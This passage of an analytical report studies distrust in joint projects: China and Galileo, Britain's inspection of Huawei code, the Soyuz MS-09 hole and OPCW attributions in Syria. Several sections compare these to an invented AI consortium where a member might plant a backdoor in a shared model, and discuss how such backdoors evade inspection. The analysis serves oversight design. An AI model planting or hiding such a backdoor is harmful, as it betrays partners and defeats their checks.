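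Pascal Rochet, chief executive of Temex Neuchâtel Time, which was building Galileo's clocks, described the sale differently. Temex had agreed to sell China 18 to 20 rubidium clocks, about three times less accurate than Galileo's, and the Swiss authorities had approved the sale. Temex could not export the hydrogen maser technology without approval from the European Space Agency, which owned it. Rochet also understood that some 80 Chinese scientists had been working on such clocks for five or six years and would probably catch up within another three or four.

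The clocks were useful to China, but it bought them openly from a supplier outside the EU. The sale is not evidence of theft, and it does not show that China needed to be part of Galileo to get them. It is much harder to trace what Chinese engineers learned from their contracts and their colleagues in Brussels.

### The fight over frequencies

The planned Chinese system, called Compass and later BeiDou-2, was to have 24 satellites in orbits like those of GPS and Galileo. Chinese officials told European governments that its encrypted signal would use the same frequencies as the PRS, and perhaps some of those used by the M-code, the American military signal.

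Two coded signals can share a frequency without disturbing each other, so the overlap would do no harm in peacetime. But jamming floods a frequency with noise, and noise that blocked the Chinese signal over a battlefield would also block the PRS there. Each side would therefore find it hard to deny the other satellite navigation without losing its own.

Europe understood the tactic because France had proposed it first. The French government wanted to put the PRS on the M-code's frequencies, which would have prevented the United States from jamming Galileo while still using GPS itself. Washington threatened to end all cooperation on satellite navigation, according to SpaceNews. In February 2004 the two sides reached the deal described in CORDIS's *EU-US agreement gives Galileo the green light*, and Europe moved its signal. Two years later China was preparing to overlay its own signal on the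 PRS in the same way.

Several European officials and company executives suspected that China was using the threat to win access to the PRS. Brian Weeden, a former American air force officer, told the Brussels round table that the overlap was a calculated response to the failed Galileo deal. Either may be right, but military value alone could explain the overlap, since France had wanted the same arrangement purely for that reason.

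The dispute also damaged Galileo's finances. The companies negotiating to run the system expected about a fifth of its revenue to come from government use of the PRS, and an overlap would make the service less attractive to governments. The security dispute was therefore partly connected to the failure of the private financing, although Galileo's business case was already in trouble.

The 2003 agreement committed both sides to cooperating on radio frequencies, but it gave neither a way to force a decision. In March 2009, after two years of talks, a Chinese official admitted that the two sides had made "no concrete progress". European negotiators had trouble finding out how Compass would work, and an editorial in SpaceNews reported that they did not know whether they were talking to the right people. Their counterparts came from the science ministry, but the army had considerable influence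 behind the scenes. Any concession from the ministry's officials would have had little effect if the army could ignore it.

Europe could not easily move its own signal again either, because that would probably have meant reopening the agreement with the United States. It asked Washington for help, but The Space Review reports that Washington declined to press Beijing. In slides for a 2009 United Nations meeting, published by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), the European side maintained that national security required the PRS to be separate from all other signals. In 2011 the Commission was still calling the overlap "a major problem for the security of the EU".

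In September 2012 the two sides agreed to discuss the matter under the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. An ITU official told SpaceNews that the agency could do little more than offer a forum, since neither system interfered with the other and no one had broken its rules. By then China had 11 satellites in orbit and Galileo had two. An industry official suggested that Europe could raise the power of its signal, but expected China to respond by raising its own.

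Both systems now work worldwide. BeiDou began global service in July 2020 with 30 satellites, and Galileo had 22 in operation at the end of that year. Beijing Review reported in 2025 that BeiDou was handling more than a trillion location requests a day and that China had exported BeiDou products and services to over 140 countries and regions.

### Did exclusion create BeiDou?

China was developing its own satellite navigation system before Europe shut it out of Galileo, which counts against the idea that the exclusion created Europe's rival. China began work on the system in 1994 and had its first version in service by the end of 2000, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System in the New Era* (2022), the Chinese government's official history. The government has an obvious interest in presenting BeiDou as a purely Chinese achievement, but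 older evidence supports this chronology. As Matias notes, a Chinese policy paper of 2000 had already made an independent system a priority. The 2003 agreement recognises "the advanced state of China's satellite navigation activities, notably the Beidou programme". China also ordered its Swiss clocks while it was still a Galileo shareholder.

Exclusion from Galileo may still have changed BeiDou. Analysts had expected the second version to serve only the military, which would explain why China was also willing to invest in a civilian system with Europe. Chinese officials made the same distinction in 2006, when they described Galileo as commercial business and Compass as a strategic interest. That November, China's official news agency announced that BeiDou would offer an open commercial service from 2008. China was about to lose its seat in Galileo, so it had more reason to serve the civilian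 market itself. It might have done so anyway, and there is the same doubt about cause and effect in Turkey's decision to develop its own fighter.

China would probably have built BeiDou even if Europe had treated it better, since no large military power wants to depend on a signal that others control. Europe had given the same reason for building Galileo. Europe might have gained some influence over the frequencies by keeping China in the project, and perhaps a counterpart with the authority to make a deal.

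### Britain loses the signal without an accusation

Britain also faced exclusion from parts of Galileo after it voted to leave the EU. It had helped to build the system, and no one suggested that it would misuse the PRS, Galileo's encrypted signal, but leaving would make it a "third country", the EU's term for a non-member. According to *Galileo* (Horten, 2018), a third country could not help design or develop the PRS, and its companies could not make the PRS security modules. British representatives would leave Galileo's governing bodies, and Britain would lose the right to use the PRS unless it negotiated new access.

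The British government wanted full access, a say in how the service developed and the right for British companies to bid for contracts. It pointed out that excluding Britain would raise costs for the remaining members and that some of Galileo's ground stations were on British overseas territories. EU officials answered with a traffic-light chart that marked British participation in PRS design and development red. Airbus told a parliamentary committee that it could win the work it was bidding for only by moving all of it from Britain to its factories in France and Germany. Britain could regain some access, but only through separate agreements on classified information, satellite cooperation and use of the PRS.

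The British were angry, and their industry stood to lose contracts. But other countries could infer nothing about Britain's honesty from the rule, because it applied to every non-member. In the invented consortium, C's accusation nearly doubled A's estimate of B's guilt, whereas a rule of this kind should leave that estimate unchanged.

The rule that took away China's seat was written in general terms and also excluded Israel. But China had more reason to see it as aimed at China, because Europe had accepted its deposit and staff before settling whether it could stay, and officials then discussed the decision with reporters as a question about China. If the 2003 agreement had reserved the PRS and the bodies overseeing it for EU members, China could have decided in advance whether a purely commercial role was worth €200 million.

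## Huawei's inspection centre in Britain

Europe dealt with its doubts about China by keeping it away from the sensitive parts of Galileo. Britain instead let the Chinese company Huawei, one of the world's largest telecoms equipment makers, into its national networks and then inspected what it supplied. Huawei was a supplier rather than a partner in a consortium, but its case is still useful because few suspects have opened their products to a foreign government for so long, and the inspectors' findings are public.

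In 2005, before the inspection centre opened, the telephone company BT signed a contract with Huawei for routers and other equipment. Officials had known of Huawei's interest but never told ministers, according to Out-Law News. Other countries were less willing to take the risk. Mobile World Live reports that Australia shut Huawei out of its national broadband network and that a committee of the US Congress warned that its equipment could undermine American security.

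### Who controlled the centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and paid for it, and about 40 people worked there. All permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, sponsored the clearances, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over that role. The inspectors, the NCSC and the telephone companies together chose which products to examine, and the NCSC approved the final list.

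In 2013 the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies called the centre "a self-policing arrangement" that was unlikely to provide enough assurance, as Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"* reported. The committee wanted GCHQ to employ the staff, or at least to supervise them more closely. The National Security Adviser then reviewed the centre in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei kept the centre, and in 2014 the government set up a board to oversee it.

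The head of the NCSC chaired the board and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Members tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if they disagreed. The government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. They reported no major concerns in 2018, 2019 or 2020, though their job was not to judge the quality of the technical work.

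Both sides had good reasons to accept the inspection centre. Britain already depended on Huawei's equipment and gained a detailed view of it. Huawei kept an important customer and could advertise its openness. Its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, told reporters that the company was "setting an example for the whole industry" by opening its source code, according to the South China Morning Post. Whether this openness convincingly signals good faith depends partly on what the inspectors can check.

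### Matching the code they read to the code that ran

A program called a compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The Banbury inspectors mostly needed to read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had made in China. If a binary did not match the source code, it could contain a backdoor that appeared nowhere in the source code.

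The standard remedy is for the inspectors to rebuild the product from its source code with the same tools and compare the result with the binary the company ships. The two may differ, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. The board called this binary equivalence.

The centre first tried to reproduce Huawei's builds from source code in 2011 and failed. Huawei's delivery team had been sending only the source code for features that British companies had bought. The full code seems to have arrived only from 2017. Even then, the builds were not repeatable. Some of Huawei's tools could produce different binaries from the same source code, and its build machines were cluttered with leftovers from earlier jobs. The inspectors could not recreate many of these conditions in Banbury.

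Careless engineering is enough to explain this, so it is not evidence that Huawei was hiding anything. But a company with a messy build process cannot prove that its binary is clean, even if the company is honest. A match between the binary and the source code would have shown only that the inspectors were reading the right code. The product could still have been unsafe, because a flaw in the source code carries over into the binary.

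An AI consortium could not use this remedy, because a repeated training run normally produces different weights.

### What the oversight board reported

The board's early verdicts were favourable. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) both concluded that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". But in those years the inspectors could not show that the code they were reading was the code the networks ran.

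The verdict changed in July 2018, when the HCSEC Oversight Board said in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) that it could give "only limited assurance", mainly because it could not confirm that the equipment ran the code the inspectors had examined. It had also learned that a critical piece of outside software would lose its normal support in 2020, while many of the products containing it were meant to last longer. The inspectors had found out more about how Huawei made its products, which had not necessarily become worse.

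| Report | Product evaluations in the previous year | Overall verdict | Inspected code matched to shipped code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | Limited assurance | One product, not yet in use |
| 2019 | 39 | Limited assurance, no material progress | No matched product in use |
| 2020 | 42 | Limited assurance, limited progress | Eight builds |
| 2021 | 24 | No overall improvement in quality | Eight builds |

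The board's harshest findings appeared in its *Annual Report 2019* (March 2019). Over a year, the inspectors had told British telephone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A newer release had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

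Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory, but in places programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. The board thought that developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and wrote that it did not believe they were "a result of Chinese state interference", though an outsider could easily have taken the redefinitions for sabotage.

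Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. The board welcomed the money but called it a proposed budget for activities not yet specified. Huawei also overstated the report's findings. Huawei (2019) said that the report "confirms that so-called 'backdoors' in Huawei technology do not exist". The NCSC had given its opinion only on the defects the inspectors found, and the board said in the same report that there was no way to be confident that the code the inspectors had read was the code in the networks.

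The law firm Skadden (2019) observed that the same report's technical detail strengthened Washington's concerns, despite the finding on state interference.

The hundreds of flaws in Huawei's equipment did little to establish whether the company was guilty of sabotage. Ordinary mistakes were so common that finding another was weak evidence of a plot. They also made a deliberate flaw very easy to hide, and Chinese hackers would not need a planted backdoor if they could find an accidental one first.

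By the time of the *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the inspectors had matched eight builds, but Huawei had done the work for this as a special project for Britain, not as part of its normal process. The inspectors also found critical flaws in equipment for fixed lines, and Huawei introduced another major problem while repairing them. To the NCSC's knowledge, nobody had exploited these weaknesses in Britain. In the *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the board praised steady progress on individual faults but saw no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

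The board, whose deputy chair was a Huawei executive, unanimously approved all four of these reports. This makes the criticism harder to dismiss as an attack by a hostile government, but it doesn't improve the inspectors' ability to find a well-hidden backdoor.

### The 2020 cap and the American sanctions

On 28 January 2020 the NCSC advised telephone companies to keep Huawei out of the core of their networks, the part that controls connections and holds subscribers' details. It advised them to limit Huawei's share of the outer parts, such as 5G base stations, to 35 per cent, and gave companies above that limit three years to reach it. The NCSC (2020) classed Huawei as a "high risk vendor", partly because of the company's poor engineering, Chinese cyberattacks on Britain and a 2017 Chinese law under which Beijing could order Huawei to act against British interests. The inspectors in Banbury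 could report on the engineering, but their findings could not change the law.

The cap limited the damage Huawei could do if the suspicion was right. In the invented power-grid project, cutting C's possible loss from 200 to 70 would raise its exit threshold from 3.8 to 10 per cent, provided the gain stayed the same. Real losses may not shrink in proportion to the cap, since a blackout across a third of a network could still be a disaster. But a cap can keep a suspect in a project without anyone having to prove its innocence. Britain's cap also kept a third large supplier in its mobile networks, alongside Ericsson and Nokia, the only other two.

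The advice for new 5G equipment lasted less than six months. The United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, but Huawei had stockpiled parts and could replace many American components with its own designs. Washington ended this workaround on 15 May 2020 with a rule that stopped foreign factories from using controlled American technology to make Huawei's chips unless they had a licence. Almost all advanced chip-making used such technology.

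The sanctions stopped Huawei from sending affected equipment or binaries to the Banbury centre, because the centre was legally part of Huawei's British company, which was also on the blacklist. Moving the centre into a separate company solved that problem in November 2020. The harder problem was that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, or build new chips with tools that outsiders had never seen. In its analysis of the sanctions, the NCSC judged that gaining confidence in such equipment would be extremely challenging and "may be impossible".

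On 14 July the government banned the supply of new Huawei equipment for 5G from 31 December 2020 and ordered the removal of all existing Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The oversight board had no say in either decision. The NCSC's analysis supports the ban on new equipment better than the removal order. The NCSC advised against buying the redesigned 5G equipment but was prepared to keep managing the risk from equipment already installed. It also warned that quickly removing all Huawei equipment from both fixed and mobile networks would be more dangerous than leaving it in place. The government reduced that danger by setting a long deadline and limiting the removal to 5G.

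As of December 2026, the companies have about a year left under the 2020 timetable. The European Union's push to remove Chinese telecoms equipment suggests that removal is expensive. Huang (2026) reports in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official* that GSMA Intelligence, a telecoms research group, estimates the EU's cost at up to $46 billion, about three times what the European Commission had suggested.

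### Did the inspection fail?

Huawei opened its code to British inspectors for ten years, though it did not supply all of the code for the first six. If the inspection was meant to dispel suspicion, it failed, because the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regarded Huawei as high risk throughout and the company still lost its place in Britain's 5G networks.

The timing suggests that the inspectors' failure to clear Huawei was not decisive, because Britain could have banned the company on those grounds in 2018 or 2019. In January 2020, after two years of "limited assurance", the NCSC still thought it could manage Huawei's presence outside the core. It changed its mind only about new equipment, and only after the sanctions threatened to make that equipment impossible to assess. It was willing to tolerate the old equipment because the inspectors knew its faults.

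The inspection probably did what the NCSC needed, which was to let Britain keep using equipment it did not trust, with a fair idea of where the weak points were. But the NCSC helped to run the scheme and also judged its success. The board described the discovery of serious defects as a sign of "the model working properly", but it could have said much the same if the inspectors had found few. The sanctions may also have given ministers a technical reason for a decision they wanted to make anyway. John Strand, a telecoms analyst, told Fortune (2020) that the pandemic had made people more worried about depending on companies from countries that did not share their values.

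### What inspectors can find out

The inspectors' most useful findings were about faults that someone could repair. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the telephone companies had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the circuit boards that relied on the ageing third-party software. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and a further 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter to update or replace. These repairs were useful whether or not Huawei was honest, because any hacker could have used the same weaknesses.

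Intent was much harder to judge. A skilled saboteur would plant something that looked like a common programming error, and the inspectors at Banbury saw hundreds of those. They could reasonably say that a defect looked like carelessness, as the NCSC did, but they could not guarantee that every defect was accidental or that they had found them all. They also could not inspect updates that Huawei had not yet written.

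The centre also had to tell Huawei about the flaws it found so that they could be repaired. It normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If Huawei had been working for Chinese intelligence, these reports would have shown it ways into British networks. For flaws of national importance, the inspectors could withhold the details until Britain had protected itself, and they did so in 2019. A consortium would need to agree on a similar rule before anyone came under suspicion.

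It would also need inspectors who do not depend on the member they inspect. In 2020 Huawei was late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The board saw no lasting harm from the late deliveries. But the inspectors needed Huawei's money, its code and, until November 2020, its legal status, so a sanction against the company also affected them.

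## The hole in Soyuz MS-09 and the International Space Station

Huawei paid for the centre that inspected its equipment, but Britain published the findings. In 2018, a Russian spacecraft began to leak while docked at the International Space Station. Russia investigated the leak itself and kept its findings secret, while Russian officials and newspapers hinted that an American astronaut had drilled the hole. The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European states had built the station together, and the partnership survived the dispute.

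### The leak and the repair

Six people were living on the station that August. The commander, Drew Feustel, was an American astronaut from NASA, as were Ricky Arnold and Serena Auñón-Chancellor. Oleg Artemyev and Sergey Prokopyev were Russian, and Alexander Gerst was a German astronaut from the European Space Agency. The Soyuz MS-09 spacecraft had brought Prokopyev, Gerst and Auñón-Chancellor in June and was due to take them home in December.

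On 29 August, while the crew slept, ground controllers noticed that the air pressure was falling. *Soyuz/Station atmosphere leak no threat to Crew* (Gebhardt, 2018) quotes NASA figures showing that the pressure fell by 0.8 millimetres of mercury an hour at first, against a permitted 0.5, and later by about 4. Normal pressure at sea level is 760, and the station's oxygen reserves would have lasted 18 days at the worst rate, so the controllers did not wake the crew. The next day the crew closed hatches between modules and searched with an ultrasonic detector. They found a hole two millimetres wide behind the toilet in the Soyuz's orbital module, a compartment that separates from the crew's capsule before landing and burns up.

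The cosmonauts covered the hole with heat-resistant tape. Mission control in Moscow then wanted to seal it with epoxy, but Feustel wanted to wait until engineers on the ground had reviewed the idea. According to SpaceNews (2018), NASA asked for time to study the problem, but Russian mission control told its cosmonauts to go ahead. This was perhaps the first major rift between the two agencies over the daily running of the station. Prokopyev plugged the hole with gauze soaked in epoxy, and the pressure held.

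Moscow had reason to hurry, since the leak had grown fivefold overnight, but the repair may have damaged evidence. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, cites Russian media reports that the crew saw traces of old glue inside the hole as they filled it. Old glue would have been a strong sign that someone had hidden a mistake at the factory, and the crew had now put fresh glue in the same place. Nobody seems to have been thinking about preserving evidence, because the leak was first blamed on a meteoroid.

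### Meteoroid, factory or crew

The meteoroid theory lasted only a few days. NASA showed photographs of the hole in a video and then removed them, but viewers had already copied them and noticed that the hole did not look like impact damage. On 3 September the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti carried reports that a worker at Energia, the company that builds the Soyuz, had drilled the hole and plugged it with glue.

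A plug could explain why the spacecraft passed its tests and flew for almost three months before it leaked. In TASS's *Roscosmos chief reluctant to reveal what caused hole in Soyuz spacecraft*, a source in the Russian space industry said the sealant may have dried out in the vacuum of space until the air pressure inside the module pushed it out. Energia may have had a similar case before. Meyer (2018), in *Sabotage in Space*, reports a former employee's story about a technician who accidentally drilled through the hull of a re-entry module, hid the hole with epoxy, and was sacked when the company found out.

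But Dmitry Rogozin, head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, told reporters in early September that investigators were considering "deliberate interference in space" as well. Someone had made several attempts to drill the hole, and the bit had slid across the metal. Rogozin also attributed the hole to a technician's mistake and promised to find out who was responsible. The drill marks did not show whether the hole was made on Earth or in orbit, because the drill could have slipped in the hands of either a careless worker or a weightless astronaut.

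Rogozin did not name a suspect or a nationality, but many in the Russian media thought he meant the Americans. According to SpaceNews, unnamed Roscosmos sources told the newspaper Kommersant that the possibility of American sabotage was under serious consideration. CGTN's *Russian spacewalkers take sample of mystery hole at space station* recounts a story, which Russian officials later denied, that astronauts had drilled the hole to get a sick colleague sent home.

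Feustel, the commander, answered on 11 September in an interview with ABC News from orbit. "I can unequivocally say that the crew had nothing to do with this," he said, and called the discussion "somewhat embarrassing". Like B's denial in the power-grid example, Feustel's did not settle the question. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a Russian space expert quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *Rogozin Wants to Know Who Made the Hole in Soyuz MS-09* (2018), made a better argument. He thought the hole almost certainly dated from before the launch, and could see no logical reason for a crew member to drill it.

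The next day Russia's deputy prime minister, Yury Borisov, called the talk of American sabotage "dangerous" and "unacceptable". He added that the pressure had started to fall only after the spacecraft had been in space for several months. This kept some suspicion on the crew, although a failed plug would explain the delay equally well. Rogozin and NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, spoke by telephone the same day and agreed to offer no explanations until the inquiry was over.

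By early October, however, Rogozin was saying that the hole was not a manufacturing defect. NASA replied in its *Statement on International Space Station Leak Investigation* (2018) that this did not necessarily mean someone had made the hole on purpose. Energia had meanwhile looked into its own work, and in September an unnamed source there told the news agency Interfax that the company had found no systemic problem on the production line but had identified "a low level of competence among individual employees". At least one employee resigned. This makes a factory mistake more plausible but does not show who drilled the hole.

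### The spacewalk and the secret answer

The orbital module would burn up on the way home, so the investigators had to collect their evidence in orbit. On 11 December Prokopyev and Oleg Kononenko, who had arrived a week earlier, went outside to examine the hull. They used a knife and shears to cut through insulation and a debris shield, neither of which was built to be repaired in space (Spaceflight Now, 2018). It took them more than five hours to find the hole. They photographed it and took samples of the epoxy and the material around it. One of them said, "I don't see any traces that can help us determine anything."

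Nine days later the capsule brought the crew and the samples back to Earth, and the module was lost. Prokopyev told reporters on 24 December that the hole began on the inside, and that investigators would have to judge when someone had made it. A hole that began on the inside ruled out a meteoroid but not a factory worker or an astronaut, since both could reach the inner wall.

In September 2019, Rogozin told students in St Petersburg that Roscosmos had all the samples it needed, and said, "It is clear to us what happened, but we won't tell you anything." Bridenstine said the next day that Russia had told NASA nothing either (Howell, 2019, *Russia Says It Will Keep Source of Hole (and Air Leak) on Soyuz Secret*). He called holes in the station unacceptable but did not want "one item" to set back the relationship.

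If Rogozin was telling the truth, Russia knew what had caused the hole despite the loss of the module, while everyone else was left with a suspicion they could not test. NASA had agreed to support a commission that Roscosmos appointed and led, and Russian investigators had the samples. Roscosmos also had a stake in the result. SpaceNews had pointed out that a mistake at Energia would hurt both Russia's most successful space company and Rogozin's own career.

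The secrecy is weak evidence for a factory mistake. Roscosmos had an obvious reason to hide one, but Russia might also have hidden proof of sabotage to protect a partnership it needed.

### The claims about Serena Auñón-Chancellor

On 29 July 2021 a new Russian module, Nauka, docked with the station and then fired its engines by mistake, which turned the station through a full rotation. Two weeks later TASS, the Russian state news agency, published an article defending Russia's record against American criticism. An unnamed official in the Russian space industry suggested in the article that Auñón-Chancellor might have drilled the hole in 2018 because of a health problem and a wish to go home early. RFE/RL's *After Near-Disaster With New Russian Space Module, More Murk Over Mysterious Holes* notes that the official gave no evidence. Kathy Lueders, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme,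 said the accusations were not credible, and NASA's new administrator, Bill Nelson, agreed. Roscosmos declined to say whether the article represented its position.

The official gave some arguments that the hole was drilled in orbit. *Hole in Soyuz MS-09 spacecraft drilled by someone unfamiliar with its design* (2021) reports one of them, that a damaged spacecraft would have failed its vacuum chamber test before launch. But a spacecraft with a well-plugged hole might have passed. The official also said that only one of eight drill marks went through the hull, and that the drill had bounced as it would in weightlessness. Rogozin had first attributed similar marks to a technician's error. A video camera at the junction of the Russian and American segments had reportedly stopped working, but that is not evidence of what it would have recorded.

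The remaining complaints were about NASA's cooperation. In TASS's *NASA astronauts reject lie detector test in Soyuz MS-09 spacecraft hole probe*, the official claimed that the Russian cosmonauts had taken the test and the Americans had refused. But an innocent person has good reason to refuse a test that might wrongly find them guilty. The official also said that Russia had not been able to examine the station's drills for metal shavings from the Soyuz. If so, the investigators missed one of the few checks that could have helped. Shavings from the hull would have been hard to explain away, though clean drills would not have cleared the crew, because someone could have wiped them.

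None of this connects Auñón-Chancellor to the hole. On 26 November 2021 Roscosmos announced that it had given all its results to law enforcement, and the newspaper Izvestia published more claims about the astronaut's health and private life, again from unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *Saga of Tiny Drill Hole in the ISS Continues*, RIA Novosti had no official information that anyone had opened a criminal case. In 2024 the fact-checking site Snopes called the story about Auñón-Chancellor unfounded. It found that the cause of the hole was still not publicly established, though many experts thought a manufacturing defect was likely.

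The official who made the accusation stayed anonymous and apparently paid no penalty for it, while the astronaut's name went around the world.

### What the station agreement offers

The partners had agreed rules for misconduct in orbit 20 years before the leak. Their agreement of 29 January 1998, which the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces, lets each state prosecute its own nationals for what they do on the station. If an astronaut endangers another partner's national or damages another partner's part of the station, the affected state can ask to consult the astronaut's government. The affected state may then prosecute the astronaut itself if, within 90 days, the astronaut's government either consents or fails to promise to refer the case to its own prosecutors.

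Russia could therefore have asked Washington to discuss a case against an American. To make progress, it would have had to name a suspect and, in practice, show some evidence. An anonymous source talking to a news agency did not have to do either. The agreement also requires partners to help one another with alleged misconduct in orbit, as far as their own laws allow. Russia could have cited this duty when asking for the drills, and NASA when asking for the sample results.

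For other disputes, any partner can request talks between governments, and the other side must agree to them promptly. If the talks fail, the partners can use conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but only if they agree on which. There is no standing independent investigator to examine a damaged spacecraft. Each partner keeps control over the parts of the station it registers, so Russia naturally ran the inquiry into its own Soyuz.

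The partners also waive claims against one another for damage caused by work on the station, so that an accident does not lead to a lawsuit. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct. It would cover an accidental error at the factory but not sabotage by an astronaut, and it might not cover a hole that a worker knowingly hid. Whether the waiver applied therefore depended on facts that Russia would not disclose.

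The two agencies consulted by telephone and through their engineers, but neither government appears to have requested consultations over a prosecution, gone to arbitration or made a claim for damage. The agreement provided a way to handle a formal accusation, but Russia never made one.

### Why the partnership survived

The obvious explanation is that the two countries depended on each other. In 2018 NASA had no crewed spacecraft of its own and had relied on the Soyuz to reach the station since retiring the space shuttle in 2011. Russia relied on NASA's payments for seats. The station itself depended mainly on Russian engines to stay in its orbit and on American solar panels for most of its electricity.

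NASA depended so heavily on the Soyuz that it kept sending astronauts on it even after a launch failure. On 11 October 2018, a few weeks after Rogozin's remarks, a Soyuz carrying an American and a Russian failed during ascent, and both landed safely. By 3 December another American, Anne McClain, had reached the station on a Soyuz. NASA's alternative to working with Russia was close to worthless, so its threshold for leaving was very high.

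The American company SpaceX began carrying astronauts to the station in 2020, and NASA moved to stop buying Soyuz seats. If the partners had cooperated only because there was no other way to reach the station, their cooperation should then have begun to weaken, and there are some signs that it did. TASS published its article about Auñón-Chancellor after Russia had lost most of its income from selling seats and had less to lose by offending NASA, although the dispute over Nauka was a more immediate reason for the article.

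But the partnership continued, even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The two sides now exchange seats instead of selling them, with Russians flying on SpaceX's Crew Dragon and Americans on the Soyuz. In October 2026 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, said the two sides had extended the exchange to 2030 at the Americans' request, according to Anadolu's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı*. NASA no longer needs the Soyuz to reach the station, so the exchange is probably insurance. If one type of spacecraft is grounded, both countries can still have people on board to look after their own equipment.

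The seat exchanges support the idea that neither side can easily run the station alone, but they do not show that dependence was the only reason the partnership survived the accusation. The hole was also easy to deal with. Engineers could see that the repair was holding and knew that the damaged module would separate before landing, so NASA could approve the flight home without knowing who had drilled the hole. By contrast, C, in the invented power-grid project, could not tell whether its model was safe without first finding out whether B had planted a backdoor. It also helped that Bridenstine declined to turn the secrecy into a public quarrel and that the Russian government never officially accused an American.

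How the partners depend on each other also matters. A partner that leaves the station cannot take a working half with it. Any state can withdraw with a year's notice. The 1998 agreement requires Canada to leave its equipment in a condition the United States can use, but places no similar duty on Russia, whose departure would be much harder to manage. But a member that leaves an AI consortium with a copy of the weights still has a working model. Forethought's proposal to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders would provide some of the station's protection, because no founder could run the model alone.

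Russia and the United States may not depend on each other aboard the station for much longer. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports that in July 2026 they agreed to extend joint operations from 2028 to 2030, although air leaks on the ageing station had recently strained relations again. By October they were discussing an extension to 2032. Russia still plans to start deploying its own station in 2028, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026). If it succeeds, its cosmonauts will have another station to work on, and the partnership could find it harder to survive another unexplained hole.

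## Chemical weapons in Syria: naming a culprit among rival states

Unlike the partners in the International Space Station, the states that have renounced chemical weapons have a standing investigator, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It oversees the 1997 convention banning these weapons, and its staff can visit sites, interview witnesses and send samples to laboratories. The OPCW had 193 member states in 2020, 41 of them on its Executive Council, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020).

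Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, and its most powerful ally, Russia, was already a member. When the OPCW investigated poison gas attacks in the Syrian civil war, both the accused state and its ally belonged to the organisation that would judge the evidence. Like A and C in the invented power-grid project, OPCW members had to deal with a partner that denied everything, although they do not build anything together.

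### How attribution moved to The Hague

At first, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could report only whether someone had used chemical weapons. In 2015, the United Nations and the OPCW set up a joint inquiry to identify who was responsible. The inquiry blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and ended in 2017 after Russia blocked its extension, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow, Damascus Reject OPCW Accusations on Chemical Weapons Attacks* recounts.

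Russia could do this because the joint inquiry depended on the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Western governments took the matter to the conference of all OPCW members, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018, a special session voted to have the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria.

The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It investigates an incident only if the Fact-Finding Mission has found definite or probable use of chemical weapons and the joint inquiry never reported on the incident. According to the team's fifth report (OPCW, 2026), it cannot compel anyone to provide evidence, convict anyone or make a final ruling that a state has broken the convention. It reports facts to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and it preserves evidence for a UN body that prepares criminal cases. The member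 states decide on any penalty.

The team's evidence includes witness interviews, medical records, satellite images, flight observations, chemical samples and pieces of munitions. For physical evidence, it tries to establish a chain of custody, a record of who held an item from collection to analysis, so that any swap or alteration would be noticed. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which it says requires "a sufficient and reliable body of information". International fact-finding bodies commonly use this standard, which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

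By January 2026 the team had issued five reports on seven incidents.

| Report | Incident | Whom the team blamed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force: sarin bombs on the first and last dates, a chlorine cylinder on a hospital on 25 March |
| 12 April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force: at least one chlorine cylinder |
| 27 January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force: two chlorine cylinders |
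| 22 February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State: sulphur mustard |
| 21 January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force: at least one chlorine cylinder |

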